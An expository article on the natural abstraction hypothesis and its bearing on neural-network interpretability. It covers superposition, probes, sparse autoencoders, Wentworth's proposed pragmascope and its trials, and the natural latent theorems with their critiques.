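# Natural abstractions as a basis for interpretability tools, and whether networks must be changed before their abstractions can be extracted

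## Natural abstractions and interpretability tools: the basic ideas

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that compact summaries of the world exist, that many kinds of learning systems arrive at the same ones, and that these are largely the concepts people already use. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) as part of his work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The hypothesis matters to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, because the same tool might work on all networks that share the same concepts. Whether it would depends on how each network stores a concept, as well as on whether it has the concept.

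### What a network offers for inspection

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are numbers that it computes for each input, layer by layer, by taking weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function to them. A common choice is ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A neuron is one position in a layer's activations.

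Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of these numbers exactly, but the numbers have no labels. The people who trained the network cannot supply any, because they designed the training process, not the mechanisms it produced. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. An investigator can split the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess, or start from a concept and search for the part that corresponds to it.

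Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as a part. The usual choice is a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a famous person. Features are hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include useless mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered limiting features to properties that humans understand, but that would exclude an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding network had learned to represent. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition also assumes much of what the natural abstraction hypothesis asserts, since "reliably" means that separately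 trained networks end up with neurons for the same properties.

Many neurons in actual networks do not match any single feature. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in a vision network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language model neuron that might fire for city names, date formats and fragments of program code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as pervasive in state-of-the-art models.

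### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. This explanation assumes that each feature is a direction in the space of activations. A feature adds its direction to the layer's activations, scaled by how strongly the feature is present, and the contributions of different features sum. A direction doesn't have to line up with a single neuron, and there can be more directions than neurons.

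Take three features, A, B and C, and two neurons whose activations may be positive or negative. Spread the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature back means multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, summing the products, and applying ReLU. Elhage and colleagues used this read-out in their toy networks, with an adjustable offset added. They expect this triangle to be the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features.

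| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap between directions adds −0.5 to each of the other two read-outs. This is called interference, and here ReLU removes it completely. When A and B occur together, they weaken each other to half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when nothing is present. Neuron 1 goes up for A and down for B or C, so anybody who studied it by itself would call it polysemantic, even though each of the three directions stands for one thing.

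The scheme works best when features are rare. If each of three features is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 7 inputs out of 1,000. If each is present half the time, they coincide in half of all inputs and the code is useless. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained small networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Wider layers have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

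These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data whose features the researchers had chosen, and the researchers cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The concern has since grown, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats interference in the weights as a central issue for explaining a whole model, not just its behaviour on one example.

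### Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

If directions carry the meaning, interpretability tools have to find them. One such tool is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one chosen property from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. For feature A above, it would give neuron 1 a weight of 1 and ignore neuron 2. A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. It also detects correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, so a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the property.

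A sparse autoencoder does without the labels. It is a second, small network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given a vector of activations *a*, it computes a long list of feature strengths *f* and then an approximation *â* of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, that is, one direction. Training minimises

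‖a − â‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. On the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would return three directions. Older methods such as principal component analysis can never return more directions than there are neurons. On real language models the method has produced features by the million, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) notes. It does rest on two assumptions about storage, namely that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. Where either assumption fails, the dictionary may be tidy and still be wrong about the network.

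*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several layers, or several models, at once. A crosscoder adds up contributions from all the layers to compute one shared list *f*, then reconstructs each layer with a separate set of directions. Directions in different layers therefore count as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point different ways. In preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, the directions of most features were far more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, so a feature can evidently persist through a network while its encoding changes.

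### The three claims of the hypothesis

None of these tools includes a theory of which features to expect, but the natural abstraction hypothesis offers the beginnings of one. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims, which need separate evidence.

**Abstractability** is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away in space or time fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A metal gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but little more than its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox.

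**Convergence** is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 distillation and critique of Wentworth's work, explains the reasoning with a mouse that flees from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat is lost in noise before it can predictably affect the mouse, but the cat's position and heading do affect it. A creature with quite different aims would need the same two facts. The paper adds two qualifications. First, each learner need only pick up some of the shared summaries. In Wentworth's example, people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. Second, the summaries have to be roughly discrete. Otherwise one learner could track a gear's speed, another a blend of speed and temperature, and a third a slightly different blend, and there would be no definite concept for a tool to find.

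**Human-compatibility** is the claim that the summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. It looks like the most doubtful of the three claims. One commenter on the 2021 post found it more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice probably depend on innate social instincts, and therefore on accidents of evolution. If convergence held but human-compatibility failed, networks would share concepts that no person has. The same tool could still find those concepts in different networks, but someone would have to work out what they meant.

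Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He hopes to settle convergence partly by proving theorems, using experiments to decide which theorems are worth proving. So far, the evidence on convergence from separately trained networks is mixed.

### The gas in a box

The world might force its observers to rely on a summary. The standard example is a gas in a sealed box, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, goes through in detail. Any real observer starts with some uncertainty about the molecules' positions and speeds, and every collision with another molecule or a wall multiplies it. Suppose, for illustration, that each collision makes the error ten times larger. An error of one part in a billion billion would then reach full size after eighteen collisions, and measuring a thousand times more precisely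 would delay that by only three collisions.

Collisions do not, however, change the total energy, the number of particles or the volume of the box. After a short time, an observer who knows these three quantities can predict as much about the motion as anyone can. The best available prediction is the standard statistical distribution of molecular speeds for a gas with those values. A superintelligence could do no better, nor could an alien that thinks in an entirely different way. The argument is meant to cover every kind of mind because it relies on collisions and conserved quantities and assumes almost nothing about how the observer thinks.

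The gas is one of the most favourable examples, but even here the cut-off between summary and detail can be gradual. A commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that a predictor with spare capacity might gain a little by checking for wind currents in the box. An observer who cares about one molecule in the next instant also needs facts that the summary leaves out. Nobody has a comparable list of conserved quantities for a tree or a city. The example shows how the world can determine what belongs in a summary, but not whether it does so for most of the concepts people care about.

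### Information and format

Suppose that two networks have both learned the energy and the particle number of such a gas. The first has one neuron for each. In the second, one neuron carries the sum of the two values and another carries their difference. Both networks hold the same information, since half the sum of the second network's neurons is the energy and half their difference is the particle number. But a probe trained on the first network would give wrong values on the second. Elhage and colleagues make this point generally for layers where no nonlinear function acts on neurons individually. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the activations and undone in the weights that follow, the network behaves identically, but every axis has a different meaning.

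A new probe would fix that, but other formats are harder to read. Imagine a third network with two on-off neurons that are in the same state when the gas is hot and in different states when it is cold. Together the neurons fully determine whether the gas is hot, but a weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of their four combinations correctly. A more flexible probe would succeed, but it would do some of the computing itself. At the extreme, one can always extract the information by running the network and looking at its output, but this gives no insight. A format is therefore readable only relative to some reasonably simple method of reading it.

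There is reason to hope that networks avoid the awkward formats. A layer begins with weighted sums, so it needs only one step to pick out a feature stored as a direction. Elhage and colleagues expect other schemes to be inefficient for that reason. This has held up well as a tendency but not as a universal rule, since Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some concepts are not stored as directions.

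According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the mathematics of natural latents, the most developed part of the theory of natural abstractions, explains a lot about which information must pass between the parts of a system but much less about how to represent it. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a "pragmascope", an instrument that would take a trained network and return the natural abstractions it has learned. A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* objected that the natural abstraction hypothesis guarantees that the information is present, but not that it is in a convenient form, and the disagreement has continued since.

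One view is that very different learners form the same summaries because they learn from the same world, and that a good enough theory of those summaries should also explain how networks encode them. Researchers can then leave networks unchanged and focus on building a tool that works on all of them.

On the other side, a network may contain every natural abstraction in a form that no simple tool can read, and the hypothesis does not rule this out. Researchers should therefore change how they build or train networks to make the concepts readable before trying to extract them.

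## The case for tools built on natural abstractions

Wentworth's argument starts with the thermometer. When two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms. *The Pragmascope Idea* points out that physics did not have to work this way. In an imaginary world, heat might always flow from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green, and from green to red. Nobody could build a thermometer there, because red would need a higher number than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. In the actual world, one number per object is enough to predict which way heat will flow, for an enormous range of objects.

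Wentworth concludes that a useful instrument needs an invariant, a regularity that holds across many different systems. If different learners converge on the same concepts, that convergence would be such an invariant, and his proposed pragmascope would then indicate what each learner can predict, whatever its design.

One weakness of the comparison is that convergence is still a conjecture, whereas people knew the regularity behind the thermometer long before anyone built one. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a later post on the theory, noted that thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and reached its concepts by trying to explain it. The theory of natural abstractions instead starts from concepts that people already have, such as dogs, and works backwards.

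### What the pragmascope would do

Wentworth took the name from the Greek *pragma*, "thing". He expected the instrument to be a Python function. It would take in a trained network, perhaps together with the training data or a simulator of the environment, and return a data structure that represents the natural summaries the network has learned. A researcher could then run it on a second network trained on the same data and compare the results. If the hypothesis is right, Wentworth expects four observations:

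- Networks of many different architectures, trained on the same data, contain subsets of the same summaries.
- Two networks with the same summaries make accurate predictions about the same things on new data from the same source.
- People who inspect the summaries recognise them as familiar things or concepts.
- A network predicts well where a familiar concept that the instrument found in it is involved, and badly where the instrument found no such concept.

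The first of these is informative only if the shared collection is small, since any two collections are subsets of some larger one. The last is the most demanding because it would expose both kinds of error. Suppose the instrument reports that a vision network has a concept of wheels but none of shadows. The instrument has missed something if the network accurately predicts where shadows will fall, and has reported something that isn't there if the network cannot predict anything about wheels.

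In 2022 Wentworth estimated that the core theory was 80 percent complete, but when it came to the form of the output, he mainly answered "I don't know yet". He had some guesses from the mathematics and expected to learn the rest by looking inside trained networks. This gap is large because without a common form for the output, nobody can compare two networks or answer the objection that a network may hold its concepts in an inconvenient format.

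A year later, *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) tied the instrument to a theorem that Wentworth hoped to prove. The theorem would state that certain structures in any system shaped by training or evolution tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers would train a network, examine the structures that the theorem identifies, and translate them into a standard form that people can read. Because the theorem would also identify structures in the human brain that match the same parts of the environment, it would justify translating between a network's concepts and human ones. Wentworth hopes to use that translation to find a good goal among an AI's own concepts and then rewrite the AI's internals so that it pursues that goal, which means that a mistake in the translation would carry over into the goal.

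### Units picked for convenience

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth criticizes existing tools for finding concepts in networks. Some of these tools treat the neuron as the part of the network that represents one concept. Others use directions in activation space, or low-rank components of a weight matrix, which can be written as a few input directions paired with a few output directions. Wentworth argues that in each case researchers chose a structure that is easy to measure and then assumed that the network uses it too. He sees polysemanticity as a symptom of choosing the wrong structure.

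The earlier example of three features in two neurons fits this account. Neuron 1 looks polysemantic, but the problem disappears when the unit of analysis is a direction instead of a neuron. Wentworth grants that some choices of unit are probably better than others, but he considers directions a guess too.

He compares the mistake with bad management. A manager has one team pile up rocks and another test widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about office space. The widget team proposes paying to have all the rocks removed and installing a resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither idea affects office space, so the manager approves both. The two jobs interacted, but not through office space, the one channel the manager had picked.

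A poor choice of unit can also make a simple system look complicated. Wentworth's example is a researcher who models a network as a decision tree, finds that the tree has to be gigantic, and concludes that the network itself is complicated. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time needs many tests to separate the points above the line *y* = *x* from those below it, although the single comparison *y* > *x* is enough.

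Some researchers think that polysemanticity is unavoidable because the world is endlessly intricate. Part of Wentworth's reply is that a unit only has to be approximately right, provided that it is approximately right everywhere. He borrows the reasoning from optimisation. Let U be what someone wants and V the measure they actually optimise, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If *x* is the best option according to V and *y* is any other option, then

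U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

so the choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε. The danger comes from measures that break down completely in some situations, as when planners judged a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails and got useless thumbtacks. By the same reasoning, a unit that stands for wheels with a little noise would be adequate, but one that stands for wheels in ordinary photographs and for something else in rare ones would not.

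He adds that science has found robust definitions before. For example, a device whose radio leakage has zero correlation with its internal signals can still leak secrets to an adversary who uses more complicated statistics. Zero mutual information rules this out because mutual information covers every kind of statistical dependence. He also takes hope from biology, where mutations can easily connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the networks in real organisms look nothing like random graphs and contain a lot of structure that people can understand.

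These examples make it reasonable to look for better units, but they do not establish that neural networks have them. The claim that tools fail because they use the wrong units is also difficult to refute, since any failure can count as evidence that the unit was wrong. It would become testable if researchers could use a theory to predict the right unit before examining a network.

A mathematical definition can also be the wrong choice, as Wentworth found when he searched for a simple probabilistic model embedded in the equations for how *E. coli* bacteria respond to chemicals. The calculation was extremely unstable because the definition left the match between model and equations badly underdetermined. A pragmascope with a loose definition of "summary" could have the same problem.

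### Whether such a tool would miss anything

Wentworth wants interpretability tools that keep working when a network's architecture changes and that link internal structures firmly to real things. He also wants a guarantee that no dangerous reasoning bypasses what the tools detect. A tool for finding natural abstractions would be of limited use if a network could do its important reasoning with other abstractions. He thinks natural abstractions are especially well suited to providing this guarantee because they summarise all the information that is relevant at a distance, so a system gains no capability by using anything else.

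This argument is persuasive for information. An AI that plans to affect distant parts of the world has to use facts that bear on them, and if the theory is right, the natural summaries contain those facts. For example, it would be hard to make plans involving a gearbox without tracking its gears.

But an odd abstraction that doesn't help a system may not hurt it either. A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* described an image classifier whose training pictures all have white backgrounds. The network needs a constant in its calculations. It has parameters for this, but it could equally well use some arbitrary combination of the white pixels, and a second network need not use the same one. Training does not remove this quirk because it makes no difference on the training data, but it does matter when the network is given a picture with a dark background. Wentworth's claim therefore gives a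 reason why networks need the natural abstractions, but not why they would contain nothing else.

A separate difficulty is that some structures may be too complex for people to understand. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* observed that a simulation of the molecules can show that methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, but nobody can explain why intuitively because too many interactions are involved. A more capable mind might work directly with structures of that size. Wentworth can reply that some natural summaries are too large for a human brain, as he has said of the genetic sequences shared by many similar trees. In that case, the tool would find the summaries, but people could not understand them.

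Wentworth also concedes that understanding a hundred parts separately does not amount to understanding the system they form. Individual weights and neurons are very simple, yet researchers still don't understand the networks they make up. Even a complete list of a network's concepts would not explain what the network does with them.

### Trials on handwritten digits and generated images

The form of the output was unknown, so Wentworth proposed starting with a way to translate between networks that did not depend on it. His first design takes two networks with different architectures that both fit the same training data perfectly, and compares everything they have learned without dividing it into concepts.

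Such networks usually have more weights than they need, so many settings fit equally well. A tiny case shows what this means. Suppose that a network computes (a + b) · x, and that the training data consist of one example with input 1 and correct output 2. The loss, which measures the error, is

L = (a + b − 2)²

At *a* = *b* = 1 the loss is zero. Raising *a* by 0.1 and lowering *b* by 0.1 leaves it at zero, but raising both by 0.1 brings it to 0.04. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss rises most steeply. Here the eigenvalue is 4 for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). Wentworth's idea was that the steep directions reflect what a network has learned from its data.

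Two networks with different weights have no directions in common, so he used the data as a go-between. If each training example *n* changes slightly, by dxₙ, the best weights shift by an amount dθ that satisfies

H · dθ = − Σₙ Jₙᵀ · Lₙ″ · Kₙ · dxₙ, with H = Σₙ Jₙᵀ · Lₙ″ · Jₙ

H is the Hessian for a network that fits perfectly. Jₙ is the rate at which the network's output on example *n* changes with the weights, Kₙ is the rate at which it changes with the input, and Lₙ″ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. In the tiny network, changing the input from 1 to 1.1 lowers *a* and *b* by about 0.1 each. In a second network that computes c · x, with c = 2, the same change would lower *c* by about 0.2. For larger networks, the experimenter finds a change in the data that moves the first network along one of its steepest directions, then works out how that change moves the second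 network. Wentworth predicted that the second would also move along one of its steepest directions.

He tried this on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network had misclassified, or had only just classified correctly, dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he was looking for did not matter much. The formula may explain this. With the usual loss for choosing between two classes, the curvature Lₙ″ is p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to one class. This is 0.25 for an image with *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 for one with *p* = 0.999, so the first image counts about 250 times as much as the second. A commenter suggested weighting the images differently. Wentworth thought this might work but did not spend much time on it before moving on to image generators.

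An image generator of the kind he used turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Its Jacobian is a table of how much each pixel changes when each input number changes slightly. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, sorts the possible small changes to the picture by how easily the input can produce them. Wentworth calls the easily produced changes degrees of freedom. Some other changes can't be produced by any small change to the input.

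Wentworth took two separately trained generators, found inputs for which both produced approximately the same picture, and found that the two roughly agreed on the degrees of freedom. He then computed the Jacobian for separate patches of a picture. Under a rough version of the hypothesis, non-adjacent patches should depend strongly on the same few input directions and otherwise be sensitive to different ones. He called this prediction "basically correct". He reported both results in brief comments, without figures, and described the work as rough heuristic testing, not as a test of carefully derived predictions.

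The results also revealed little about the networks' internals. As one commenter objected, networks that work very differently inside can behave identically on the data, and methods like these cannot distinguish them. For example, the tiny network has the same outputs and Hessian for a = b = 1 as for a = 101 and b = −99, although the second setting reaches the answer by cancelling two large numbers. Another commenter argued that similar Hessians would be unsurprising in two networks with zero loss, since their outputs are nearly the same, and that comparing networks with some remaining error would be more informative.

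The objection applies fully to the image generators, because anybody can compute the Jacobian from inputs and outputs without looking inside the network. It applies less exactly to the Hessian, which also depends on how the weights enter the calculation. The trials therefore offer modest support for the idea that separately trained generators learn the same structure in pictures. They don't show whether the generators encode that structure in similar ways, and a pragmascope would have to read the encoding.

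### The attempt at a product and the change of direction

Simulated environments proved difficult too. Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulations by mid-2022, but he did not get them. He and another researcher tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and basically failed. The theory advanced faster. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents, which, unlike Wentworth's earlier mathematics, can handle approximation and do not require infinite systems.

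They then spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor built on top of an existing image generator. Users would change natural latents inside the network, and if these matched human concepts, an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture instead of a patch of pixels. The earlier trial had only tested whether anything in an image would move in a natural way, but now the two wanted to move one person's head.

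They tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. The editor did not work very well, and they say they got little useful feedback from it and consider the project a major mistake. The failure is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a crude method may fail on a network that does contain natural abstractions, and the result did not show whether the theory, the method or the network was at fault. It does count against any claim that the theory was nearly ready for use. Later in 2024 they spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid simulation, also without notable results.

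Wentworth chose image generators because he wanted data close to the physical world. He argued that patterns in pixels are easier to trace back to actual dogs and people than patterns in words. Several researchers disagreed, and one argued that text is cleaner and corresponds more directly to human concepts. At the time, Wentworth also held that nobody can say much that is useful about a network's representations without first characterising the patterns in the environment that they represent.

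By the end of 2025 he was trying two approaches, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls "territory-first" and "mind-first". Territory-first research looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries suitable for any observer, as collisions do for a gas. The work on natural latents is part of this approach. One open problem is to find the laws that connect the summaries to one another, such as the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature. Another is why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes and connecting lines, and whether that form suits all high-level descriptions.

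Mind-first research would train several kinds of network on images or video of physical systems and look for what their representations of those systems have in common. Ideally, researchers would discover how networks encode patterns without first knowing what the patterns are, and could then read the patterns out of networks. This approach is much less developed. Wentworth thinks it will probably build on singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss, but says the theory does not answer the central question of how a network represents its environment.

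A commenter doubted even the foundation, arguing that singular learning theory in its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas real training moves from one setting to a nearby one. Suppose a network has to learn whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Finding only some of the positions does not improve its performance, so the number of steps ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the size of the solution. Networks more easily learn solutions built from small pieces that each help immediately. What a network represents may therefore depend on the route that training took as well as on the world, and a mind-first theory would have to separate the two.

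## What the natural latent theorems guarantee

Two models can make identical predictions while their internals have nothing recognisable in common. This problem, popularised by W. V. O. Quine, is an obstacle for any tool that has to match a network's concepts with a person's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that in some circumstances one model's concept must be a function of the other model's internal variables. The central proof is only a few lines long, and how useful it is for a pragmascope depends on its assumptions.

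### Two agents who make the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be two regions of a photograph, or a box of gas now and the same box a minute later. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each also uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the observations. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, and Bob's, Λᴮ, may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that hers can be worked out from Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

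Both latents have to meet one requirement, mediation. A mediator accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so the two are independent for anyone who knows it:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If the observations are rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias is a mediator. Earlier rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

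The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if each observation is enough to work it out alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and redundant. The paper illustrates redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which you can read off any small patch of a picture of it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent, at least approximately. It is redundant because any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and it is a mediator because, given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about a distant one.

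Since real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, the paper measures the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of extra bits that someone who knows X₁ needs to specify Λ. Approximate redundancy requires

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

and approximate mediation requires that, given Λ, the two observations share at most a small amount of information, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

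### The proof

The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable with two possible values, 0 and 1. Suppose that, given Λ, Λ′ equals 1 with probability *q*. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) also each equal 1 with probability *q*, because both are equal to Λ′. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, the two functions would disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). But redundancy means that they never disagree, so *q* must be 0 or 1. Therefore Λ determines Λ′.

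With approximate conditions, the errors add:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Alice has her guarantee if her latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

The paper also proves the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It is trivially a mediator, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. For the guarantee to cover both choices, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy.

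This step shows that the guarantee requires little of Bob's latent. If his latent is the raw pixels of the left half of a photograph, he has formed no concept, yet Alice's latent is still a function of his. A network like that would satisfy the theorem, but the interpretability tool would have to do all the work of finding the concept.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

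The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, X₁ and X₂. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant because the second batch usually has the same median. Carol can compute the first batch's median from that batch with no error, and someone who sees only the second batch needs 0.058 more bits on average to specify it.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The first batch's median is therefore very uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

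The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch gives its own median exactly, the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is not extremely loose here.

However, the median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for less than one of the nearly four bits of information the two batches share. The bias comes closer, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly, so it has to be rounded. Coarser rounding leaves more dependence between the batches, while finer rounding makes their estimates more likely to differ in the last digit, so an approximate natural latent has to balance the two errors.

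How one groups the data also matters. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, and the proven error bound grows with the number of separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, which makes the bias a much better natural latent.

### Where a real network may break the assumptions

**Agreement on predictions.** The paper allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but requires Alice's and Bob's predictions to match exactly, though only for X₁ and X₂. Even there, a network and a person, or two networks, will differ somewhat, and probably most on unusual inputs, where a safety tool would be especially useful.

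The theorem also requires the network to have a latent that mediates between parts of the data. This is a fair assumption for an image generator, which has to capture how the parts of a picture go together. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs is less likely to meet it, because it may discard the lighting and background that the left and right halves of a photograph share.

**Alice and Bob must split the data into the same X₁ and X₂.** *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, shows what can happen if they don't. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, each reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side but the distance doesn't, so the side is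 no longer redundant.

Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division because its interactions are local. He argued that a variable mixing five distant patches of space is unnatural, and that nothing in an agent's stream of sensory data would mix them that way. The theory is unaffected by how each patch is described internally. The critics were only partly convinced. They considered the centre of mass a reasonable variable even for a large number of particles, and pointed out that many small, overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that involves the whole system. Locality seems a good guide for images of physical scenes, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for text.

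**The guarantee requires that a natural latent exist.** An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are otherwise independent. Many pairs of variables don't meet these conditions. For example, two fair coins that land the same way 90 percent of the time share about 0.53 bits of information. A constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of this shared information. The first coin's result is a perfect mediator, but someone who sees only the second coin still needs about 0.47 bits to specify it. Neither is close to a natural latent. According to the paper, a distribution may have no natural latent, even an approximate one, and the interesting cases are usually approximate.

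The theorems also do not show that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two plausible reasons to expect it, though neither is a theorem about neural networks. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it is useful to a system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it is useful to a system that must not depend too heavily on any single input.

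### Having the information and being able to read it

Even if every assumption holds, "Bob's latent determines Alice's" means only that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's. That function could be impossible to compute in practice.

*Natural Abstractions* makes this point with one-way permutations, which rearrange a set of values in a way that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. A standard candidate raises a fixed number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With 3 as the fixed number and 7 as the prime, the powers 1 to 6 give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Each remainder appears once, so it determines the power, which is easy to look up among six entries. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits, no known method for ordinary computers recovers the power in a reasonable time. If a network stored Alice's latent in this form, the latent's conditional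 entropy given the network would be exactly zero, but no known probe run on an ordinary computer could recover it in a reasonable time.

Training probably won't encrypt a network's latents, because later layers have to use them, but this argument relies on how networks compute rather than on the theorems. Even without encryption, a simple probe can't read the latent in the earlier example, where it is encoded in whether two neurons agree.

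Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded in their critique that the theory cannot express the claim that matters for interpretability. When people say that two systems have learned the same abstraction, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and ordinary information theory does not measure how easy translation is. The critique mentioned an existing version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the results might largely carry over to it, but considered it very plausible that this would require significant extra work and important changes.

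Wentworth agreed completely, and said that encoding had been his main topic for the past month and would probably remain so for a while. But *Natural Latents*, published more than two years later, is again entirely about information, and at the end of 2025 *The Plan − 2025 Update* still listed "What representations are natural?" among the open questions. The update mentions one possible lead in commutative diagrams, which describe calculations where two routes must give the same result. When Wentworth and Lorell apply these diagrams to neural networks, the approximate solutions include sparse activations, in which most neurons are inactive at any time. Sparse autoencoders assume something similar about features. The update does not claim to have derived a representation format.

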